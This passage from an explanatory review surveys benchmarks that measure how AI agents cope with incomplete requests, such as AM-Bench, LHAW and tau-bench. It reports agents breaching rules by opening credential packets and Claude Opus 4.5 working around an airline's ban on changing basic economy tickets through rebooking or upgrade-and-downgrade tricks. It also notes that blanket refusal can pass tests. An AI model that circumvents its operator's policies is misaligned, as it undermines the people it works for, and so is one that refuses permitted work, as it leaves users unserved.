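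Earlier replies therefore do harm in some conversations, but deleting them all is a poor remedy. Much of the remaining difficulty may lie in combining facts from different messages. Handa and Azad found signs of this. Even when the search had found every relevant document in both forms of the test, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

### Restating everything

If scattering facts across messages is part of the problem, repeating them together should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the user's last message repeated every fact. In the other, each new message repeated all the earlier ones.

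| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Conversation | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Conversation with everything repeated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Conversation with everything repeated at each turn | 65.3% | 61.8% |

Repeating all the information in a final message recovered about half the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points higher when it received the same facts as a list in a single message. The difference must come mainly from the conversation before the final message, so the same restatement works better in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users who aren't making progress to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

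Restating the request also helps with newer models and when the request changes. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a perfect statement of the user's current request at every turn of the database conversations. When the user switched tasks, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it scored on complete requests. Only the researchers' software could guarantee a perfect statement. A real product would have to write its own and would sometimes get it wrong.

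In systems that search documents, how much a final restatement helps depends on the search method. Handa and Azad found that it recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for three methods, but only 7% to 39% for the other four. The three successful methods first use a language model to pick out names or key terms. The others search with the user's wording more directly, and a list of conversational fragments makes a poor query. BM25, a standard keyword method, lost 11.7 points when it was given such a list instead of the original question, without any conversation.

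Restating everything at the end is also difficult in practice because a product doesn't know which message will be the user's last. It could restate the request after every message, as the mediator does, or just before an action that is hard to undo. A travel assistant could write "One seat to Portland, Maine, on Friday the 14th, leaving after noon" before it pays. The traveller could then correct the restatement, which none of these experiments allowed.

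### What the simulated user gives away

The users in these tests volunteer missing details whether or not the assistant asks. In the 2025 test, a good question can change which detail comes next, but it can't draw out anything the user would otherwise have withheld. In the main version of the evolving-intent test, even the order of the details is fixed in advance.

Asking for clarification could achieve little in the document-search experiment. About 41% of the assistants' replies in conversation asked for it, nearly as many as tried to answer. Yet in 98.7% of the conversations, the clues came out in the order Handa and Azad had planned.

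These tests therefore measure whether a model can combine facts, revise an answer and follow a change of task, but they do not measure whether it asks good clarifying questions.

It's also unclear whether the losses would be larger or smaller with real people. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, since their simulated user cooperates and eventually supplies every detail. But their user also never objects to a wrong answer. A real traveller who sees a booking for Oregon will usually say that it's wrong, which gives the assistant a much clearer signal than "nothing before noon".

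The same feature affects training. Chen and colleagues' models learned to wait because the next message in their training conversations always brought more information. If a real user adds nothing unless asked, an assistant that only waits will never get the detail it needs.

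## What agents do when information is missing

Several research groups have deleted details from agents' tasks to test whether the agents notice. In some experiments, nobody answers questions, so researchers can observe what agents do on their own. In others, a simulated user can reply, so researchers can also measure how much answers help.

### Goals, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues published AM-Bench, the largest experiment without a user, in October 2026. Its 48 tasks are office and command-line jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, compiling a sales report or setting permissions on a directory. Each task comes in the seven versions described earlier. Five models, each run in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs with a limit of five minutes each.

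Each task includes some tools that do the job and others that offer a wrong goal or data source, or open material the agent is supposed to leave alone. A program then scores each run on completion, which requires the right result and the prescribed steps, and on compliance, which requires that the agent broke none of the rules in the complete version. A run succeeds only if it passes on both.

| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
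|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Each kind of missing information caused a different problem. Agents seldom finished when the goal was unclear. When the context was unclear, they also used the most computation. With ambiguous context, they processed about 69% more text than on the complete version of the task, probably because they were comparing possible sources. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as usual but broke the rules.

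The 12.5% for missing goals makes agents look worse than they are, because a run counts as unfinished if the agent asks for the goal, even when asking is the sensible response. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version without a goal gives the file's location and what the agent must not open, but not what to produce, so an agent can succeed only by guessing. It is more worrying that agents asked in under a third of these runs. In a sample of runs by the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent neither finished the job nor broke a rule in 112 of 141 runs, and it had asked for information in only 55 of those 112.

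High scores on the complete tasks did not carry over to the incomplete versions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 83.8% on complete tasks and 17.0% across the six incomplete versions, while GLM-5.3 scored lower on the complete tasks (68.9%) but higher on the incomplete ones (23.7%). This reversal is bigger than those in the conversation tests, but those tests eventually gave the assistant every fact.

### Rules that nobody stated

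When constraints were missing, the agents scored zero for breaking rules that nobody had told them about. In one task, an agent has to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that follows this instruction and opens the packet fails.

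It's hard to call that the agent's failure. A careful human assistant might well have opened the packet too, so the task doesn't meet the condition of task validity, which requires that an agent with the ability being tested can pass. The score also doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones, since all 20 combinations of model and harness got zero.

Recording the breach is still useful because the credentials are exposed whoever is to blame, and because people writing requests want to know what happens if they leave out a rule. When tasks were complete, agents broke the rules in at most about 1% of runs, so they usually obey a rule they have seen. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state constraints before anything else. That advice seems sound, but an ordinary omission is probably less dangerous than the 4.7% compliance rate suggests, because some of these requests steer the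 agent towards the forbidden material.

A fairer test would count a breach against the agent only if it could have found or inferred the rule. Suppose the traveller's employer requires approval for fares over $400. If the policy is in a folder the agent can read, booking a $600 ticket without approval is the agent's mistake. If only the traveller's manager knows the policy, the agent has done nothing wrong, though the traveller still has an unapproved ticket. An agent should be able to infer some rules without a document, such as not opening a file labelled as someone's credentials when the job doesn't require it.

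The ambiguous version of the meeting task comes closer to this standard. It still bans clearly secret material, but the agent must decide whether it needs the readiness profile. However, the tool descriptions still present the forbidden items as part of the final submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents finished the job but broke a rule in 38.6% of runs.

The completion score has a milder form of the same problem. In the directory task, an agent must check the permissions as its last action, even if the directory is already correct. If an incomplete version of the task leaves out a prescribed step, an agent can fail even when it produces the right result.

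### What the agents' questions might have gained

Nobody replies to the agents in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimate what an answer would have done from the matching complete runs. For each run, they calculate

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of the same system's three runs on the complete version that succeeded.

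Suppose an agent tries the line-counting task three times without being told the goal. The first time, it asks what to produce and stops. The second time, it submits a word count, which is wrong. The third time, it happens to submit the line count. Its observed success rate is one in three. If the same agent succeeded in two of three runs on the complete version, the estimate changes the first result from 0 to 2/3 and leaves the others alone:

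(2/3 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 5/9, or about 56%

The questions would therefore have gained about 22 percentage points.

The estimate raises success with missing goals from 12.5% to 36.6%. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of those runs, and 95.2% of the runs with a question had failed. The complete runs matching those failures succeeded about 80% of the time. With ambiguous goals, the estimate raises success only from 25.0% to 31.6%, so estimated success is higher with missing goals than with ambiguous ones, although measured success was lower. Agents are more likely to ask when they have no goal than when they have a vague one they can guess at.

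Questions would have helped little when agents weren't told about a rule. Agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing rules. In 64.8% of those cases, the matching run with complete information succeeded, so questions would have led to success in an estimated 3.2% of runs. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

The estimate makes several assumptions:

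- The question draws out everything that was missing, however narrow it was.
- The agent then works as well as if it had received the complete request at the start.
- Nothing it did before asking matters. An agent that opened the credentials and then asked a question gets a clean record.
- Asking costs the user nothing.

The second assumption is doubtful, since models do worse when they receive the same facts over several messages instead of one. The estimate is therefore probably too high for the questions these agents asked. It also does not measure how often agents would ask if they knew someone would answer.

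### How the harness changes asking

Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw, averaged over the six incomplete versions. NullClaw is slightly behind Codex in observed success but 6.4 points ahead in estimated success because of the questions its agents asked.

NullClaw accounts for almost all of the variation in asking rate between harnesses. Without it, the average rate differs more between models than between harnesses. Agents in NullClaw also asked more often on complete tasks, by about 6 points, so some of their extra questions were unnecessary.

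The effect of the harness also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). UnderSpecBench also found that changing the harness changed how often a model asked. An asking rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a developer who changes either one needs to measure it again.

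Instructions about how to work can have a similar effect. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on office tasks. Telling the model to write a plan and then carry it out raised the share of runs in which it asked a question from 73% to 80%. Most of the increase came from tasks where the missing detail didn't matter. On those tasks, the share rose from 58% to 88%. There were only 15 of them, but the result suggests that planning can make an agent ask more without making it better at choosing when to ask.

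### What an answer is worth on long tasks

LHAW, released in February 2026, contains 285 versions of long tasks with details deleted. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace; and SWE-Bench Pro. Agents can ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user answers those about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

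Pu and colleagues run agents several times on each shortened request to check whether the deleted details mattered. If the agents never succeed, the missing detail is "outcome-critical". If they sometimes succeed and the results vary, it is "divergent". If they reliably succeed, it is "benign". The researchers discard a request if deleting the detail turns it into a different but valid task, as when "users between the age of 18 and 34" becomes "users".

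Results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas show how much answers can help. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column comes from the paper's measure of gain per question.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, user available | Runs with a question | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | about 7 |
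| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | about 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | about 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | about 7 |

Most of the benefit of having a user came on tasks with outcome-critical gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of those tasks alone and 70% with a user. On tasks with benign gaps, its success rate rose from 90% to 100%, a difference of two tasks.

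GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. Whether 14 questions are too many for one more solved task depends on how much asking burdens the user and how much harm a failure does, as in the rule for when to ask. Gain per question isn't enough to decide this, because a model can score well on it by asking very little and leaving many failures unresolved. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but its success rate rose only 4.8 points when a user was available, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2.

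The results on SWE-Bench Pro are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one, while the other three models' scores changed by between −1 and +4 points. Without a user, GPT-5.2 had solved none of the outcome-critical tasks and all of the others. This would be expected if tasks were classified as critical based on GPT-5.2's own runs. If so, part of its gain may come from retrying tasks that were selected because it had failed them. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same "critical" tasks without asking anyone, so missing information that prevents one agent from solving a task may have little effect on another.

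Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time is more valuable. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different notes about the user and measured the average share of checkpoints it passed, so partly finished work earned some credit.

| What the note said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
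| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The model adjusted how often it asked questions in response to the notes, and the first questions were the most valuable. Moving from the very busy user to the waiting one added 142 questions and 8.9 points, about half the gain per question of the first 124. The model also asked more when the missing information mattered, averaging 0.99 questions per run on critical tasks for the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks for the busy one. Models in other tests barely adjusted to the stakes when they had to infer them, whereas here the note stated outright how disruptive an interruption would be.

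Success also depended on how the researchers hid a detail. In a trial on TheAgentCompany with Gemini 3 Flash, success was 29.6% when they deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue" instead of a precise colour code. The vague version contains more information, but Pu and colleagues suggest that it encourages confident wrong assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt a question. By contrast, AM-Bench found lower success with missing details than with ambiguous ones. Its versions with missing details remove more of the surrounding clues, so the two results may not conflict.

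### When an answer stops helping

An answer can arrive too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this on 84 of the LHAW tasks. They turned off the agent's ability to ask and sent it the missing detail partway through each run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model normally took on the complete task.

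They expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on the missing detail. At time t, the most an answer can be worth is

value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail)

A wrong idea of the goal affects nearly everything that follows, so a correction should quickly become less useful the later it comes. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models chose the wrong format without a correction. If the correction came at 10%, the agent used the right format from the start. At 50%, two of the models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished. A missing data source should do less damage, because an agent can search for the right table and learn something useful as it does.

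The success rates below again count the best of three attempts:

| Missing detail | Complete | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, data source | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
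| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal added 38 points when it came 10% of the way through a task, 10 points at 30%, and none by 70%. An answer about the data source helped slightly up to the halfway point. Giving agents the constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas, even at the start. Too few tasks were missing background knowledge to show when supplying it stops helping.

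On SWE-Bench Pro, all three kinds of answer in the table still helped at 90%. This may be partly because an agent can often revise a patch after learning something new. The experiment's design may also contribute, because some of these tasks normally take only one action, and for those the detail arrives at the same moment in all five conditions.

The SWE-Bench Pro results and most of the MCP-Atlas results for goals don't fit the paper's claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. In those MCP-Atlas results, late answers were about as good as none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points means little. In a stricter statistical test, answers gave a clear benefit only for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and only up to 30% of the way through the task.

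### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%.

These rates are low for agents whose instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool to get it. But the rates depend heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues found that, on a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%.

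Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. This is plausible when the goal is missing, since a question halfway through would come too late on MCP-Atlas. However, the models asked their questions on TheAgentCompany, where agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so timing made little visible difference. Success was between 8% and 12% no matter when agents received an answer about the goal, compared with 12% when they received none. The evidence that agents ask late is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking late lowered their success in these sessions.

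### Noticing gaps in software tasks

Asking early helps only if the agent can tell that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents can do this, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each issue that left out most of the detail, including code and error messages. Agents saw either the full or the short version and could ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions and recorded what each agent did in its first three turns.

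| Model | Encouragement to ask | Short issues where it failed to ask | Full issues where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Neutral | 100% | 0% |
| | Strong | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement improved Sonnet 4 in both columns, so it became better at telling the versions apart. Llama missed fewer gaps than Sonnet 4, but only because it asked about nearly every issue. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. All of these models are now old.

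In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the short issues. This raised the share of issues they fixed by up to 74% compared with working alone. Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its success rate on full issues, Sonnet 4 about 61% and Llama about 54%. They fell short even though the simulated user could reveal which files needed changing, which the original issue might not have said. These shortfalls are direct evidence against AM-Bench's assumption that an agent works as well after an answer as it would from a complete request.

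The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as the intended behaviour. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and averaged about six questions per issue, compared with four for Sonnet 4. The two fixed similar shares of the issues, 46% and 41.8%. Even when the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 incomplete software tasks, likewise found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant answers offset the useful ones.

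### Approval and impossible requests

An agent may need to speak to the user even when the original request was clear. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks built around nine simulated apps for things like shopping and music. The tasks cover three situations, which could all arise in one shopping errand. Suppose a user asks the agent to return a shirt and buy a larger one. The agent finds several recent shirt orders and has to ask which one the user means. It then discovers that the larger size is out of stock, so it has to report that the request is impossible and ask what the user wants instead. Finally, the price of the replacement has gone up, and the agent needs approval before paying.

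Of the tasks, 306 involve one of these situations and 210 combine two or three. The researchers made these tasks by altering complete ones, so they know what the agent has to learn from the user. The simulated user has a list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about anything not on the list, the user gives a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". A program can then check whether the agent asked for everything it needed and whether it finished the task.

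Claude Opus 4.7 performed best, completing 48.6% of tasks and 35.7% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of tasks, but 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's private information in advance. About three-fifths of its failures therefore seem to come from dealing with the user, and the rest would remain even if it never had to ask for information.

The approval tasks raise the question of unstated rules again. Chen and colleagues describe a user who says in advance when the agent must check, for example if the price has risen. An agent that pays anyway has ignored an instruction. They also describe tasks in which an action becomes more expensive or irreversible and the agent is expected to recognise that it needs approval. That is reasonable if the price has increased dramatically. But users would disagree about whether they wanted to hear about a small increase, so test designers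 need to specify which users they have in mind.

### Newer models

Models released in the second half of 2026 still fail many tasks that begin with incomplete requests, even when they can ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help.

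The researchers make two copies of the agent's state at the end of the questioning. One copy builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. The other answers about five questions per project on what the client wants, and can get partial credit. Using separate copies prevents these questions from revealing requirements to the copy that builds the software.

| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score on understanding the requirements |
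|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also built more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. This doesn't prove that better questions caused the difference, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both asking questions and building software. The gap between the two columns doesn't measure building errors either, because one misunderstood requirement can make a whole project fail but lowers the understanding score only partly.

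SWE-Clar instructs agents to clarify important details before they start, so it doesn't test whether they would ask without the instruction. Data from real projects give some support for asking at the start. In the Upwork conversations where clients disclosed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The remaining 30.8% came later, so an agent that can ask only at the start has to elicit them before the client would normally mention them.

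## How a finished conversation is scored

Two capable assistants can handle the same request in different conversations. One might ask the traveller which Portland and which Friday they mean, while the other finds both in the calendar and asks only about the fare. A grader therefore can't compare each reply with a model answer. Tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, mostly ignores the wording and checks what the agent has changed by the end of the conversation. Other tests also score how the agent reached that result.

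### One airline task

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in June 2024 with tasks in retail support and airline booking. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the airline section as 50 tasks on a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it.

OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that routes requests to many providers' models, explains how the scoring works and gives examples. In one, a customer wants to move five business-class reservations to economy and to know how much this will save. The test goes as follows:

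1. The simulated user receives private instructions describing what the customer wants. The agent never sees them.
2. The agent receives a policy manual and the tools. Under the policy, for example, it can't cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours ago just because the customer asks.
3. The two exchange messages. The agent has to find the five reservations, change each one and work out the saving.
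4. When the conversation ends, a program applies the task's reference solution to a fresh copy of the database. It then compares the result with the database the agent left behind.
5. The program also searches the agent's messages for "23553", the saving in dollars.

The score is the product of the two checks, each of which is 0 or 1:

reward = database matches × required information appears

In one run, GPT-4o mini downgraded all five reservations correctly but told the customer that the saving was $14,965, so it scored zero.

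Under this design, the agent can ask questions in any order, phrase them in any way and look up any number of records, because none of that changes the database. But each task needs exactly one correct final database. If two flights would suit the customer equally well, the reference solution still contains only one, and an agent that books the other fails. The same applies to payment cards. The task's writer therefore has to give the simulated user a preference about everything that affects the database.

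The customer's first message can be underspecified, but the test's designers must still write a complete request, spread across the private instructions, the policy and the database. They give the private instructions to the customer rather than the assistant.

### When the user also has tools

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change anything, but people who call technical support often have to do part of the work themselves, such as restarting a phone. Barres and colleagues built tau2-bench, released in June 2025, to test agents in this situation. Its new telecom section gives the simulated user a simulated phone with 15 tools that read its settings and 15 that change them. If a customer has no mobile data abroad, the agent may need to enable roaming on the account and then talk the customer through turning off airplane mode.

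A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a command that creates it, one or more that fix it, and a condition that should hold afterwards, such as "service is connected". The program combines faults, then checks that all the fixes together solve the whole problem and that no smaller set of them does. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and chose 114 of them for the benchmark.

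Telecom tasks are also scored differently. Tau2-bench allows five kinds of check:

- whether the final database matches the reference
- whether particular conditions hold at the end
- whether the agent conveyed the required information
- whether every action in the reference solution occurred
- whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"

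The telecom section uses only the second check. It accepts any final state in which the phone works, so there doesn't have to be a single correct database. But it would also pass an agent that restored the service and needlessly changed something else on the account.

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user. The agent received a written summary of the problem and the conditions for success, and it controlled the phone itself. The faults and checks were the same with and without a user, much like the earlier comparison between complete requests and conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with a user than without one, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. The scores may have dropped because the agent had to find out what was wrong through the user, because it had to get the user to fix it, or both.

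This loss has largely disappeared for the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 98.2% on telecom with a user, so working without one could add at most 1.8 points. Anthropic had added instructions to help Claude avoid known mistakes and to stop the simulated user from ending conversations incorrectly. The result still suggests that today's agents can guide a cooperative simulated user through a known procedure.

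### Corrected tasks and current scores

The current version, tau3-bench, dates from March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it corrects tasks in all three older sections, using an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others. Future AGI, a software vendor, counts more than 75 fixes. Anyone quoting a tau-bench score should therefore name the version.

Tau3-bench also adds a banking section, in which the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules and sometimes for the names of the tools it needs. For example, if a customer disputes a transaction, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Success still depends on the final state of the database. At launch, the best model solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding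 the rules was not the only difficulty.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the original tasks. The table shows how scores have changed since. The recent retail and telecom figures come from Anthropic's system card, the airline figures from OpenRouter, and the banking figures from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*.

| Section | Earlier score | More recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74% (GPT-4.1, June 2025) | 88.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
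| Airline | 56% (GPT-4.1, June 2025) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, November 2026) |
| Telecom | 34% (GPT-4.1, June 2025) | 98.2% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Banking | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

The rows show general progress but can't be compared precisely, because the testers used different simulated users and prompts. OpenRouter notes that changing the model that plays the user changes the scores.

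The airline section no longer separates good models well. The top 50 entries on OpenRouter's leaderboard are within about six points of one another, and many of their scores vary by two or three points between runs. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare how well different providers run the same model. Banking is now a better test of the strongest agents, although its top three models are also within a point of one another.

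Sierra has also added spoken versions of the older tasks. Text agents that reason before replying solved about 85% of the original text versions. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% of the spoken versions with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Many failed at the start of the call because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the customer. The database check is the same for speech and text, so the results are easy to compare.

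### Succeeding every time

OpenRouter describes two runs of a task in which the policy forbids cancelling a reservation. GPT-4o mini refused to cancel it in one run and cancelled it in the other. A company that uses such an agent to serve customers needs to know how consistently it will handle the same case correctly. Tau-bench introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task.

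To estimate it, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the average over all tasks of

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, and the researcher wants pass^2. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts, and in six of them both attempts are successes. The estimate is 6/10, or 0.6. Simply squaring the success rate would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average because it allows the same successful attempt to count twice.

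A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its estimate for each task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The same agent has a pass@2 of 1 because it failed only once, so every pair of attempts includes a success. The "best of three" results from LHAW, described earlier, are pass@3 scores.

The two measures move apart as k grows, and how far they do so depends on where the failures fall. Here are two imaginary agents that each succeed in 80% of all attempts:

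| | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 8 tasks in 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 64% | 33% | 96% | almost 100% |

The first agent is predictable, so its owner can send the other two kinds of case to a person. The second can handle every kind of case, but none of them reliably. Anthropic recommends pass@k when one success is enough, such as when a developer can try several solutions and keep the one that works. It recommends pass^k when customers expect the same service every time. A traveller books a ticket once, so they don't benefit from the best of five attempts.

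Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate was 49% on telecom tasks, about the same as on airline tasks, but its pass^k fell faster on telecom tasks as k rose. A low pass^k doesn't prove that the agent was inconsistent, because the simulated user also varies between attempts.

### What the final state misses

The most obvious weakness of final-state checks is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the reference solution makes no changes, so any agent that leaves the database alone passes, which favours overcautious agents. In the run where GPT-4o mini refused the cancellation, it looked up the reservation and explained the 24-hour rule, but an agent that refused every request without reading it would have scored the same on this task. The task includes a statement that the agent should refuse, but in OpenRouter's set-up no person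 or model checks whether it did.

The search for required information is crude too. An agent that reports the saving as "$23,552.50" fails because the program searches for "23553". One that gives the right figure and later replaces it with a wrong one would pass, because the figure only has to appear somewhere. The search also misses any other false statement. When GPT-4o mini made the forbidden cancellation, it promised a refund of $208. If it had made that promise without cancelling anything, the database would have matched and the run would have passed.

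Every failure scores zero, as with q × s, whether the agent misquoted a saving or cancelled a ticket against the rules. Time and effort don't affect the score either, unless the agent reaches its step limit. Sierra found that some models took nine times as long on the banking tasks as others with similar accuracy, a difference that a waiting customer would notice.

An agent can also lose marks for the simulated user's mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The user made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 6 of 50 in retail and 3 of 50 in telecom.

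### A loophole or a better answer

The best-known dispute over a tau-bench score concerns Claude Opus 4.5. The airline's policy bars agents from modifying basic economy reservations, so when a customer asked for such a change, the expected response was a refusal. Opus 4.5 found two ways to give the customer the new flight. In one, it cancelled the reservation and made a new booking, reasoning that this was not a modification. In the other, it used a rule that lets basic economy passengers change cabin. It moved the customer to a higher class, where changes are allowed, then changed the flight, and in some cases moved the customer back down.

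The model appeared to act out of sympathy for the customer. When one customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. These runs failed because the database no longer matched the reference.

Anthropic's guide to evaluations says that Opus 4.5 failed the task as written but found a better solution for the user. The system card praises the model's close reading of the policy but also describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions. It advises companies to write policies that rule out the outcome they want to prevent, not just one method of reaching it.

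The two descriptions partly reflect different interests. The customer was better off, but the agent was working for the airline. The airline would probably mind some workarounds more than others. A customer who moves to a higher cabin and stays there has paid for a ticket that allows changes, so the airline loses little. A customer who then moves back down gets a changeable ticket at the basic price, which the rule seems designed to prevent. Cancelling and rebooking is legitimate if the ticket qualifies for cancellation, for example because the customer bought it within the past 24 hours. Otherwise, the agent has broken a different rule.

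Scoring against a single reference database gives the same zero to a run that found a route the policy allowed and to one that ignored the policy altogether. Two experts could reasonably disagree about some of these runs, so the tasks fall short of Anthropic's own standard for a good task. When Anthropic stated in the policy that no route to a modification was acceptable, the model stopped using the loopholes, so it could evidently follow the rule once it was complete.

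Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, which fixes the loopholes and several other problems in the tasks and their grading. The corrections changed the comparison between models:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
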